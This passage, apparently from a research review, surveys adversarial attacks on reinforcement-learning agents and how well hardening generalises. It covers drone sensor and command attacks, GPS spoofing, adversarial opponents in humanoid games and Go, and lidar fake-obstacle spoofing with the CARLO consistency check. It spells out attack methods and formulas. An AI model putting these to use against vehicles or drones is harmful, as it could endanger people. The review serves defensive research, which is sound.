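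Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, also trained for the opposite of consistency. They worked with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The simulated robot had to put an object on a plate. For each observation o, the researchers made one version with a different background and no distracting objects, o_same, and another with the target object moved, o_moved. They added two terms to the PPO loss:

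L = L_PPO + α KL( π(· | o) ‖ π(· | o_same) ) − β min( c, KL( π(· | o) ‖ π(· | o_moved) ) )

The α term penalises a change in behaviour when only irrelevant things have changed. The β term rewards a change in behaviour when the target has moved, up to a limit c. Success rates in unfamiliar conditions were:

| Training | Target in unfamiliar positions | Average over four kinds of change |
|---|---|---|
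| PPO | 56.5% | 46.3% |
| PPO with the α term | 67.9% | 58.9% |
| PPO with the β term | 53.3% | 48.0% |
| PPO with both | 69.4% | 62.9% |

Learning to ignore the background made the robot better at responding to a moved target, probably because the altered images always left the target untouched. This is good evidence that training for consistency doesn't always make a policy less responsive. The β term alone did slightly worse than plain PPO on moved targets, which makes sense because it rewards any change in behaviour, including a wrong one.

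A developer could use the same approach against false obstacles, with one term for ignoring injected cars and another for reacting to real ones. Peng and colleagues tested no attacks, and they relied on a simulator that identified every object exactly. A developer who injects fake cars in a simulator would also know which cars are fake. The approach would still fail against an injected car that produced data identical to a real car's.

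## Does robustness carry over to kinds of attack left out of training?

A developer who trains a policy to ignore injected cars has to choose which fakes to inject, and an attacker can use others. The evidence is mixed on whether the training still helps against those. Standard adversarial training failed almost completely when the attack moved to a sensor that had always been accurate in training, and in another test several hardened drones did worse than an unhardened one. Some agents kept much of their robustness, usually when they had a memory or a source of information that the attacker had not corrupted.

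A new attack can differ from those in training by being stronger or more frequent, affecting a different sensor, lasting for many steps instead of one, hiding obstacles instead of adding them, or occurring during a different task. Researchers have tested each of these differences, but mostly with attacks that corrupt a drone's position, motion or commands. None of these experiments trains an agent on one kind of false obstacle and tests it on another. They are only indirect evidence about false obstacles, because a drone can often check its own position against other sensors, whereas an obstacle may appear to only one sensor.

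### Attacks on a different sensor

The drone experiments in *ARMOR* include the clearest test of whether robustness carries over to attacks on a new sensor. A simulated quadcopter has to fly to a randomly chosen point while an attacker adds errors to its sensor readings. For example, an attack on the GPS makes the reported position drift by 1 to 20 metres, and an attack on the gyroscope makes the reported orientation swing back and forth by up to 90 degrees. A flight succeeds if the drone gets within 5 metres of its goal, and counts as a crash if the drone leaves preset safety bounds.

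The control system, also called ARMOR, learns in two stages. The first gives the drone help that it will not have in flight:

1. A "teacher" network receives the drone's position, orientation and rates of motion. It also receives facts that only the simulator knows, namely which sensor is under attack, which readings are false, how large the error is and how long it lasts.
2. The teacher compresses all of this into a summary of 20 numbers, with an estimate of how uncertain the summary is.
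3. The control policy learns by PPO to fly from this summary alone. It never receives the raw readings.

In the second stage, a "student" network learns to produce the same summary without the inside information. It receives the last 200 time steps of sensor readings and minimises

L = ‖l − l̄‖² + ‖a(l) − a(l̄)‖² + L_attack

Here l̄ is the teacher's summary, l is the student's, and a(l) is the action the policy takes given l. L_attack penalises wrong guesses about the type of attack. In flight, the student replaces the teacher and the policy stays the same.

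The researchers compared ARMOR with RARL, the method in which a second agent learns to attack. When training covered the attacks, the two were close. ARMOR completed about 87% of flights on average and RARL 83%, and neither crashed. The researchers then trained each system on attacks against one sensor and tested it on attacks against others:

| Trained on | Tested on | RARL success | RARL crashes | ARMOR success | ARMOR crashes |
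|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Gyroscope | 0% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| GPS | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 0% | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Gyroscope | GPS | 5% | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| Gyroscope | GPS and accelerometer | 5% | 80% | 55% | 8% |

RARL completed 78% of flights under gyroscope attack when its training included such attacks, but none when it didn't. A policy with no defence also completed none, and it crashed every time, while RARL crashed less often. ARMOR's success rate fell much less when training left out the kind of attack being tested, from 83% to 60% under gyroscope attack and from 87% to 70% under GPS attack. Most of its failed flights missed the goal without crashing.

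ARMOR's memory may explain much of this. A drone's position, speed and orientation are physically linked, so a false orientation soon stops matching the drone's movement. With two sensors under attack, fewer accurate readings remain to compare, and success fell by a further 10 to 15 percentage points. But the experiments do not separate the effect of memory from that of the teacher's inside information, because the only version of ARMOR without one also lacks the other. A RARL policy with the same 200-step history would be a fairer comparison. The paper also does not report the number of test flights, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

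The drone in these tests has no obstacles to avoid. If it learns to ignore false gyroscope readings, it can still estimate its orientation from other readings. A car that ignores an obstacle in its lidar data needs other evidence that the road is clear.

### Attacks on a different command

In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) studied an attacker who leaves the sensors alone and overwrites the drone's commands in memory, after the policy has chosen them and before the motors carry them out. The ASGARD system has a teacher and student similar to those in ARMOR, an earlier system Pattabiraman worked on. It adds a "monitor", a small network between the policy and the motors. The monitor receives the student's summary, the possibly altered command and a prediction of the drone's next state, and outputs a corrected command.

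The drone has four commands: pitch moves it forwards or backwards, roll moves it sideways, thrust moves it up or down, and gain sets its overall speed. Salehi and Pattabiraman trained ASGARD and ARMOR on attacks against one command and tested them on the other three. Each cell below shows the success rate, with the crash rate in brackets. The third column is a controller that has neither a student network nor a monitor, which they tested separately:

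| Trained on | Tested on | No defence | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Roll | 19% (80%) | 18% (81%) | 80% (12%) |
| Pitch | Thrust | 61% (3%) | 50% (10%) | 60% (6%) |
| Pitch | Gain | 64% (35%) | 80% (15%) | 91% (5%) |
| Gain | Pitch | 18% (69%) | 16% (82%) | 44% (10%) |
| Gain | Roll | 19% (80%) | 14% (86%) | 81% (18%) |
| Gain | Thrust | 61% (3%) | 64% (4%) | 96% (0%) |

After training on pitch attacks, ASGARD on average completed 77% of missions and crashed in just under 8%, while ARMOR completed 49% and crashed in 35%. After training on gain attacks, ASGARD on average completed 74% and crashed in 9%, while ARMOR completed 31% and crashed in 57%.

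ARMOR's figures look worse beside those of the undefended controller, which averaged 48% on the first three tests and 33% on the other three. Training ARMOR on one command attack therefore brought almost no overall benefit against the others. This is not surprising, since ARMOR was built to handle false sensor readings and cannot correct a command after the policy has issued it. The memory and inside information that helped against attacks on a new sensor were not enough against these command attacks.

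ASGARD's robustness carried over unevenly to attacks left out of training. It completed at least 94% of missions under each of the gain, pitch and thrust attacks when training included that attack. Under thrust attacks, it completed 96% after training on gain attacks but only 60% after training on pitch attacks, no better than with no defence. A system can therefore do well on average across several new attacks and still be seriously weak against one of them.

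The policy computes its command from the student's summary, which the monitor also receives. The monitor could therefore learn to recompute the command and disregard the altered one, which would work against any command attack. This is an inference from the design, and Salehi and Pattabiraman do not discuss it. The uneven scores suggest that the monitor learned this solution only in part, much as Ahmed's agents only partly learned to round faint walls down to zero.

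That solution depends on an uncorrupted copy of the information. Salehi and Pattabiraman assume that the attacker cannot alter the student, the policy or the monitor, which sit in read-only memory. A car facing an injected obstacle has an uncorrupted copy of the scene only if at least one of its sensors is out of the attacker's reach.

### More frequent and more persistent attacks

Attacks can also differ from training in how often they occur. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, simulated delivery drones broadcast their GPS positions and adjust their speeds to stay at least 100 metres apart. At each one-second step, with probability R, the attacker replaces everything a drone observes about itself and its neighbours. The false values can be wrong by up to 60 metres in each direction, 2 metres per second in speed and 5 degrees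 in heading. The attacker calculates them in a single step:

Ξ = S − κ ⊙ sign(∇V(S))

S is the true state, Ξ is the false one, and κ lists the largest error allowed in each number. V is a network's estimate of future reward, ∇V shows how that estimate changes with each input, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. Like FGSM, the attack shifts every number in the state by the full amount allowed, in the direction that lowers V. Drones earn less reward when they are close together, so the attack probably makes traffic look closer than it is. That would make it more like a false hazard than a hidden one, but the paper does not report which way the false positions usually moved.

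The ordinary policy had almost no near-collisions until the attack rate R reached about 0.25, and the hardened policy had almost none until about 0.35. Training had included rates of up to 0.5, so the hardened policy began to fail at rates it had trained on. Only the results above 0.5 test attacks outside the training range, and those attacks used more frequent false values but not larger ones. The hardened policy still had far fewer near-collisions than the ordinary one at these higher rates.

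The training used two penalties:

λ₁ KL( π(· | S) ‖ π(· | Ξ) ) + λ₂ KL( π₀(· | S) ‖ π(· | S) )

The first penalty discourages the policy π from acting differently on true and false observations. The second keeps its behaviour on true observations close to that of π₀, a policy the researchers had already trained without attacks. When they removed the second penalty, the drones had many near-collisions even with no attack. Training for consistency could ruin a policy, as with Zhuang and colleagues' drones. With only the second penalty, the drones flew well at low attack rates but much worse at rates above about 0.5.

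The researchers also prove a limit on the average loss of value under attack:

loss ≤ [ γR / (1 − γ) ] Q_max √(2B)

B is the cap on the average size of the first penalty's KL term, Q_max is the largest possible value of any action, and γ is the discount factor. The limit grows in proportion to R, but it relies on the assumption that the attacker's chance of success at each step doesn't depend on earlier steps. Under that assumption, with R at 0.35, the chance of ten false observations in a row is about 1 in 36,000, so a drone that wrongly speeds up soon gets a true observation and can slow down again.

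In real GPS spoofing, the attacker often matches the genuine signal first, takes over the receiver, then slowly moves the reported position in one direction, so that each new position looks plausible after the last. The proof does not cover this attack. The researchers expect the hardened policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent, though they did not test this. Their policy receives only the current observation and its own previous action, so it has no earlier observations to compare against to detect a slow drift.

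Two of the other studies tested gradual attacks. In *ARMOR*, the GPS error grew steadily or in small steps, within the same size limits as before. RARL's success rate fell from 82% under the usual GPS attacks to 63%, and its crash rate rose from zero to 18%. ARMOR completed 81% of its flights and still had no crashes. Under gradual attacks on the roll command, however, ARMOR crashed on every flight, while ASGARD completed them all. Memory helps against a gradual attack only if the agent can also correct what the attacker has changed.

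*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* trains drones against PGD attacks, whose changes vary from step to step, and tests them with a GPS position that is wrong by a fixed amount for the whole flight. The researchers strengthened the PGD attack in small stages. At each stage, they adjusted the network that predicts future reward to keep the distribution of its prediction errors close to that of the previous stage. The idea is that attacks may alter observations in many ways, but all do harm by disturbing these predictions.

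Under the constant GPS error, the resulting policy reached its destination in 99% to 100% of flights. The best of four other hardened policies did so in 20% to 24%, and several of the four did worse than the ordinary policy. Hardening against one attack therefore seems to have made some policies less robust to another, as it did with Korkmaz's brightened Atari screens.

Two details weaken the result. A flight counted as a success if the drone arrived within 500 steps, even if it flew too close to an obstacle on the way. The attack also influenced which policy was tested. The developers compared three stages of training under a constant GPS error with eight moving obstacles and kept the one that avoided conflicts most reliably. The three stages differed only slightly on average, so this choice is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 percentage points, but a strict test would keep the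 new attack out of every decision about the policy.

The researchers also offer a guarantee for unseen attacks, which limits the change in performance to at most a constant times δ, plus terms for the limited amount of data. Here δ is the distance between the prediction errors under the new attack and those at the last stage of training. An engineer has to run the new attack to measure δ, so the guarantee explains why robustness might carry over but can't show in advance that it will.

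### Attacks that hide obstacles

The same drones also faced an attack that makes obstacles seem farther away. If the drone is at P and the nearest obstacle at P_obs, the attacker shifts the drone's apparent position in the direction

u = (P − P_obs) / ‖P − P_obs‖

which points straight away from the obstacle. The shift begins only when an obstacle is near, and it grows gradually so that it resembles real motion. The obstacle stays in the observation, but the drone has less reason to avoid it. This is a mild removal attack, and training had not included it.

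Most policies still reached their destinations. The policy trained in stages earned the highest rewards and took up to 22% fewer steps than the best of the other hardened policies. It also had the smallest gap between its apparent and actual closest distances to an obstacle. The researchers take this to mean it kept a more accurate internal picture of the danger.

That conclusion goes too far, because the gap was calculated from the drone's true and false positions, not from anything inside the network. The attacker's shift depends on how close the drone flies to an obstacle and takes time to build up. A policy that passed obstacles quickly, or at a greater distance, would therefore have a smaller gap without recognising that anything was wrong. That habit would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the policy can tell real hazards from spoofed ones. The rewards are also weak evidence of safety,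 because the penalty for entering an obstacle's safety zone, as printed, is largest at the edge and falls to zero at the centre, though this may be a misprint.

A developer can also defend against hidden hazards without training on them. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) adds an input filter to a delivery-drone policy that had never been exposed to an attack. The attacker continuously makes other drones seem farther away and slower to approach. The filter assumes a largest possible error and, in the policy's inputs, moves the drones as close together as that error allows. The policy then responds to this worst case as if it were true.

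With the assumed error at 70% of the attacker's maximum, two drones could look up to 84 metres closer along each axis than their reported positions indicated. Near-collisions fell by 90%, from an average of 0.24 per episode to 0.02. But without an attack, they rose from 0.02 to 0.08. Zongo and Wei warn that the drones will slow down more often than necessary, but did not measure the effect.

The filter makes drones respond more to all traffic, whether or not its reported position is accurate. In signal detection terms, it lowers the threshold for responding but leaves sensitivity (d′) unchanged. It would probably make an injection attack worse, since a false drone would look even closer than the attacker placed it. Zongo and Wei expect the filter to work well with adversarial training, but they did not test it on a hardened policy.

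An attacker with more access can remove a reading altogether. Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026), in *ADMISSABLE*, trained simulated walking robots against an adversary that hides one input for a whole episode. The robot should do as well as possible in the worst case:

max over π of min over u of v_u(π)

where v_u(π) is the reward that policy π can expect when input u is missing. One group of robots trained with every input missing equally often. For the other group, the researchers regularly measured how much reward the robot earned without each input, then hid the most damaging ones more often.

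The second group did better in the worst case on all three robots, with the largest advantage on Ant, which has 105 inputs. The first group's Ant did very badly without its most important input. Its training had included that failure, but only in about one episode in 105. An attack included in training can therefore do as much damage as a new one if it is rare enough there. The same could happen to a car trained equally on hundreds of kinds of false obstacle if one kind were much harder to recognise than the rest.

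Stahlhofen and colleagues did not test kinds of failure that were absent from training. Their robots also had an easier problem than the target of a removal attack, because each robot received a list showing which input was missing. When an attack removes a pedestrian from a car's lidar scan, the car receives what looks like an ordinary scan of an empty road.

### New tasks and new patches

The remaining possibility is that the attack is familiar but the task is not. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested this on robots controlled by vision-language-action models. Their attacker places a patch, a specially designed pattern, in the camera's view. Adversarial training against patches is slow, so the researchers tried to reuse it:

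1. They took robots that had learned other tasks and hardened the part of each network that processes images.
2. For each robot, they subtracted the network's old parameters from the new ones. The difference Δᵢ is the change that hardening made.
3. They averaged these changes and rescaled the result.
4. They added it to a robot that had learned a different task and had never trained against patches.

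The formula for the rescaled change is

Δ = r Δ̄ / ‖Δ̄‖

where Δ̄ is the average change and r is the average size of the separate changes. In the main simulation, the changes from two sets of tasks had little in common (their cosine similarity was 0.09), so averaging shrank them from a size of 10.6 to 7.8. Rescaling made a large difference. On one set of new tasks with patches in both camera views, the unhardened robot succeeded 22.2% of the time. The plain average raised this to 76.6% and the rescaled one to 95.4%, close to the 96.2% of a robot hardened on those tasks directly.

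The researchers then printed patches and tested a real robot arm on four tasks, such as opening a drawer and stacking a cube, with 100 trials per task in each condition. Average success was 68.0% without a patch and 20.3% with one. Hardening transferred from other tasks raised success with a patch to 45.8%, and hardening on the task itself raised it to 48.5%. The paper does not report how well the hardened arms worked without a patch. In simulation, transferred hardening lowered success without an attack by at most about 5 percentage points.

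Robustness therefore carried over to new tasks almost completely. Zhang and colleagues also tested a new kind of attack, though only in simulation. They had hardened some robots against EDPA, the patch attack used in the other experiments, and now exposed them to AGSD, short for attention-guided semantic disruption. They repeated the test with robots hardened by SARF, another training method. On one set of tasks the success rates were:

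| Hardening | Under EDPA | Under AGSD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| EDPA, same tasks | 60.4% | 2.8% |
| EDPA, borrowed from other tasks | 59.2% | 2.0% |
| SARF, same tasks | 74.6% | 73.0% |
| SARF, borrowed from other tasks | 72.4% | 71.8% |

Robots trained on EDPA attacks had almost no protection against AGSD attacks, even when the cameras and tasks were the same as in training and only the attack method changed. SARF protected against both, but it comes from the same earlier paper as AGSD, so AGSD may not have been an unseen attack for SARF.

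Patches disrupt a robot's vision without necessarily making it perceive an obstacle, and these robots had to handle objects, not avoid them. Still, the EDPA result is a reason not to rely on a single injection method when hardening a car. Replayed lidar points, a mirror's reflection and a projected pedestrian differ physically at least as much as two attacks on the same camera, so success against replayed lidar points would be little reason to expect success against the other two.

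## Does it survive an attacker who trains against the hardened agent?

The evidence so far suggests that hardened agents usually don't survive such an attacker. In most published tests, an attacker who trained against a hardened agent found a new way to beat it, often using a small fraction of the resources that went into training the agent. Hardening did make some attacks harder to find or carry out. Most of these tests involve games, so they are indirect evidence about false obstacles.

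Training against the agent is a harder test than a list of attacks that its developers left out of training. A constant GPS error is the same whichever drone receives it. An attacker who practises on one particular drone can try millions of errors and keep those that cause trouble, and so find whatever the training missed. Let V(π, ν) be the reward that policy π earns against attacker ν. A test with k prepared attacks measures

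min over ν in {ν₁, …, ν_k} of V(π, ν)

while an adaptive attacker looks for

min over all permitted ν of V(π, ν)

The second value can't be higher than the first, because the prepared attacks are among the permitted ones. No search covers every possible attacker, so the true minimum may be lower than the lowest value a tester finds. Attack tests can therefore reveal a weakness but can't rule one out.

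### Opponents that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that were already skilled at competitive games. Other researchers had trained the robots by self-play, in which agents practise against earlier versions of each other, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each robot's policy and used PPO to train an opponent against it for 20 million steps. The opponent could not inspect the robot's network, and it could change what the robot observed only by moving its own body.

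In a game called You Shall Not Pass, the robot under attack runs for a finish line and its opponent tries to block it. A normal opponent won 47% of games. The newly trained adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's observation of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. This blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, so the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner observed. But the blinded runner lost 78% of games to the normal opponent. Tested only against the adversary, it would have looked almost perfectly hardened, even though it could not react to any opponent.

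Testing with strange opponents that weren't designed to exploit the agent would have missed the weakness. Opponents that moved at random or lay motionless won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass. However, in a sumo game where falling over means losing, the adversaries did worse than normal opponents against two of the three humanoids.

The researchers then hardened the runner by training it for another 20 million steps, with half the episodes against the adversary and half against a normal opponent (Gleave, 2020, *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*). The adversary's win rate fell to about 10%. The normal opponent's rose by about 9 percentage points, to 57%, a fairly small loss for the runner. Another runner, trained against the adversary alone, resisted the adversary about as well but lost its ability to play against the normal opponent.

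When the researchers trained new adversaries against the hardened runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. They lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so they were real hazards, unlike the first adversary, which was harmless unless the runner reacted to it. The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so it was probably easy to trip even before hardening could have taught it to ignore bodies on the ground.

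Gleave regards the change as progress, because the adversary now has to make physical contact. On a road, the equivalent would be that an attacker can no longer stop a car with a phantom and has to put a real object in its way. That is riskier for the attacker, and stopping for the object would be the correct response.

In a later experiment, hardening reduced normal performance much more. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies adversaries that are third parties, such as other cars on a simulated highway, and that mislead the victims by how they move. The researchers retrained a team of victims in the video game StarCraft II against one fixed set of adversaries. The team's win rate under attack rose from 0% to 80%, but without an attack it fell from 95% to 35%. The researchers also tested an existing defence called PATROL. The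 victim using it won 82% of games under attack, but only 38% after they retrained the adversaries. They changed the density of adversaries at the same time, so retraining may not explain the whole drop.

### Three defences for a Go program

The humanoids were not especially capable, and better agents might be harder to fool. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this with programs that play the board game Go at or above the level of top human players. Go should favour the defender because both players can see the whole board, an attacker can make only legal moves, and playing well against attackers need not conflict with playing well in general.

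The researchers also knew which weakness to fix. An earlier team had trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, and then captures the whole ring. Amateurs can easily avoid this by capturing the group inside first. Tseng and colleagues examined three defences:

1. KataGo's developer had begun to start a small share of its practice games, at most a few tenths of a percent, from hand-picked positions with such rings.
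2. The researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.
3. They trained a new program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, and its developer had suggested that this made large rings hard to judge.

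The first two defences worked well against the original adversary. The researchers then trained new ones, which could query the hardened program's network but not read its parameters. The results depend on how far the program searches ahead, measured in "visits" per move. KataGo needs about 64 to play at a superhuman level. The last column compares the computing used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with that used to train its victim:

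| Defence | New adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Final adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
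| Nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The "gift" attack was a new kind, in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. After the developer added positions from this attack and a newer ring attack to KataGo's training, the researchers found another ring attack that worked. The transformer's adversary is the only one that used more computing than its victim, and most of that computing went into the original adversary it started from.

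The nine rounds gave some protection. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games when the hardened program used 512 visits per move, but only 4% at 4,096. However, the hardened program played worse than the KataGo network it started from, losing 66% of games against it with equal search.

In the version of the paper published in 2025, Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences make attacks harder but not impossible, and that attackers have the advantage. They found that learning to resist any one fixed attack takes little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. They suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and recommend developing faster ways to find attacks and training that generalises better from each one.

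KataGo's developer explains the poor generalisation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the study. Rings can differ in size, in the state of the groups inside and outside them, and in many other ways, so there are a huge number of combinations. These rings rarely occur when KataGo plays itself, which leaves it with many separate weaknesses. An adversary finds one or two and has little reason to look for more, so correcting those may leave most of the others in place.

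### Do repeated rounds of attack and defence converge?

In theory, the contest can have a stable end. In a zero-sum game, under standard mathematical conditions,

max over π of min over ν of V(π, ν) = min over ν of max over π of V(π, ν)

where π and ν may choose their actions at random. A pair of policies that achieves this value is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. A defender who reached one would have nothing to fear from a new attacker with the same permitted actions.

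Alternating training may never reach that point. Each side usually finds a good response rather than the best one, and the two sides can cycle through the same strategies. Among the humanoids, the adversary beats the ordinary runner, the blinded runner beats the adversary, and the ordinary runner does better than the blinded one against a normal opponent. A defender who always trained against the latest opponent could therefore keep switching between the two kinds of runner.

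Hardening can also end too early if the attacker is weak. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid movement, warns that an attacker trained in a zero-sum game may stop improving, after which the defender overfits to it. Mathematical results often rely on restricting the attacker. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) analyses convergence for an idealised driving game in which the adversary must stay close to a reference model of how traffic moves, a restriction that someone attacking a real car doesn't have to follow.

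Both sides kept improving in the Go experiment instead of going in circles. The final program beat the adversaries from all eight earlier rounds, and the final adversary beat every earlier version of the program. Nine rounds were not enough to exhaust the attacks, and it is unknown whether many more would be.

Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, ran a similar contest that included false obstacles. AI coding agents wrote and revised the attack and defence programs, which took the place of trained policies. The target was Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, in the CARLA simulator. In each of eight rounds, one defence program faced five attackers that could interfere with the messages between parts of the driving software. The car had to travel 60 metres.

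In the second round, all five attackers kept the car from finishing in time. The defending agent noticed that false objects, false speed limits and false stop requests all had the same effect later in the software chain. It added a "recovery driver" that operated the car's controls directly, and in the third round the car reached its goal every time. But the recovery driver stopped driving whenever another program was also sending commands to the controls. In the fourth round, an attacker deliberately sent such commands, and the car crashed. Later attackers targeted the recovery driver's lidar data and made false obstacles appear intermittently, though the car still finished despite the false obstacles in the last two rounds.

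Over all eight rounds, the car reached its goal in 18 of 40 runs. The road had no other traffic, so the successes do not show whether the defended car could tell false vehicles from real ones or would have driven into both. In a parallel contest, a walking robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs against attacks that could stop it when undefended, partly because attackers learned to keep false readings just inside the defence's limits. Benaharon and colleagues ran each contest once, so neither shows how longer contests would turn out.

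Even if repeated training between agent and attacker did converge, the agent might not learn to recognise fakes. Equilibrium guarantees only that no permitted attacker can lower the agent's reward further. In Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, the policy that ignored its observations did better under attack. If real hazards are rare in training, or hitting them carries only a small penalty, repeated rounds could likewise favour a car that ignores obstacles.

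### What wider variety in training can buy

A simple experiment suggests that more varied training can remove a weakness altogether. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained five simulated robots to carry two boxes to a cart while a person walked on the other side of a road. Neither the robots nor the person could cross the road, so the person was irrelevant to the task. During training, the person chose each step at random and so stayed within a small area.

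With this person present, the robots scored close to the maximum of 6 points. The researchers then trained simulated people to lower the robots' scores. When such a person loitered near the edge of the map, a robot could stop moving for the rest of the episode. In the worst case, the average score fell by 126%, to below zero. Freezing in this situation is a false stop even though the person is real, because the person can't get in the robot's way.

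The robots could have avoided this by ignoring the person's position, but they had never learned to. The weights connecting that input to the rest of the network did not shrink to zero, so positions rarely seen in training could still affect the robots' actions.

Lim and Soh then trained new robots with a person who covered much more of the map by walking in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before turning. These robots averaged at least 5.27 points against every adversary. Their networks still gave weight to the person's position, so the robots may have learned to act correctly wherever the person stood. It is unclear from the paper whether the adversaries had trained against the new robots. If they had trained only against the old ones, the result shows resistance to known attacks but not to an adaptive attacker.

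The map was small enough for a wandering person to cover most of it. Other tasks have far more possibilities, so training against enough variety takes much more computation. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, trained agents against groups of opponents, then trained new adversaries against those agents. In Laser Tag, a game on a grid, an adversary needed nearly twice as many training steps to beat an agent that had practised against 80 opponents as to beat one trained by self-play. But because those opponents also had to be trained, the defence took about 81 times as much computation. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the hardened agents on average.

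In Simple Push, a game with only a few sensible strategies, adding more than two opponents brought little benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed may depend on how many broad strategies a game has, not on how many numbers an agent observes. If that holds for false obstacles, a developer might need examples of each broad way to fake an obstacle, but not of every possible arrangement of lidar points. Go gives a reason for doubt, because its many different rings look like one strategy to a person but were separate problems for KataGo.

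*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports little benefit from training agents in a "league", where they meet many different opponents. In a two-player game, newly trained PPO opponents succeeded against league-trained agents 94% of the time from either side. Against agents trained by a simpler method, independent PPO, they succeeded 96% of the time on one side and 91% on the other.

More varied training can help an agent use whatever evidence there is and make it less likely to react to irrelevant details, but it still can't help against a perfect fake.

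### The attacker's costs and access

Defenders can reply that an agent need not be unbeatable if beating it takes too much computing. Tseng and colleagues define "training-compute robustness" as the least computing needed to train an attacker that wins a chosen share of games. For a share of one half, this can't exceed the computing used to train the agent, because a copy of the agent would win half its games against the original. Experiments can only set upper limits on this robustness, since someone may later find an attack that needs less computing.

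In the known cases, the compute needed to train an attack varies widely. Gleave and colleagues trained each humanoid adversary in about 8 hours on four processor cores. In Go, the separately trained ring attack in the table took about 1,400 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a graphics processor running for a day. That would deter a casual attacker, but it is only about a fifth of the roughly 6,600 GPU-days used for the nine rounds of hardening.

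Attackers also need access to the agent. Czempin and Gleave point out that a developer who offers an agent only through an online service can limit how often anyone uses it. They expect their defence to stop many attackers who have few resources, but not a government. A car maker has less control, because an attacker can buy the car and experiment on it in private. Developers of safety-critical systems also tend to test a policy and then freeze it, which gives the attacker a fixed target. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep changing in response to attacks, though each change to a car's policy would need its own safety tests.

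Limiting attackers' access to an agent helps less if attacks trained against other agents also work on it. In Lim and Soh's experiment, an adversary trained against one robot cut another robot's average score by 6.05 points. The original Go adversary did much worse against the vision transformer, winning only 2.5% of games before it trained against that program.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that fixed defences for language models have also failed against adaptive attackers. However, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) finds that training the attacker and defender together makes such attacks succeed less often.

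How hard an attack is to find also matters less once someone has published it. A human Go expert learned several of the new attacks from the adversaries' games and repeated them against the hardened programs by hand. A spoofing pattern that stops one model of car could spread in the same way, and later attackers would need only the equipment to reproduce it.

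## Do checks for physical consistency separate real from false better than training alone?

Checks for physical consistency can separate real objects from false ones better than training alone. In one direct comparison, a lidar attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time after adversarial training, but only about 5% of the time with a check based on how solid objects block light. Later attackers evaded the check by placing fake objects where they were consistent with that rule.

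Physical consistency checks test whether an apparent obstacle behaves like a real object, while training changes how the policy responds to it. A real object blocks the view of whatever is behind it, moves continuously, and is visible to other sensors and observers. A fake may lack at least one of these properties.

### Solid objects block light

In the early attack on Baidu Apollo, 60 false points were enough to create a vehicle, although a real car 5 to 8 metres away returns about 2,000. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) investigated why. Real cars return few points when something partly hides them or when they are far away. The researchers took the points of 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI, a collection of road recordings, and moved them to 5 to 8 metres in front of the lidar with nothing in between. All three detectors they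 tested still reported every car, and they did the same for 100 cars that had been more than 30 metres away. The detectors had learned to recognise partly hidden cars without learning that something must be hiding them.

Copying such patterns gave the researchers an attack that succeeded more than 80% of the time against all three detectors, without any knowledge of their internal workings. But it leaves evidence. If 60 points stand in for 2,000, most of the laser pulses aimed at the fake car pass straight through it and return from the road or objects behind. The researchers' check, CARLO, measures this for each detected car with two ratios:

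g = points behind the box / all points in the box's line of sight

f = empty volume inside the box / total volume of the box

The detector draws the box around the car. Both ratios are low for a real car, because its body stops the pulses and hides its interior. CARLO first calculates g, which takes about 5 milliseconds and settles the clear cases. For the others, it calculates f by dividing the box into 25-centimetre cells and tracing which cells the pulses crossed. That takes about 100 milliseconds, but few cars need it, so the average is 8.5 milliseconds per car.

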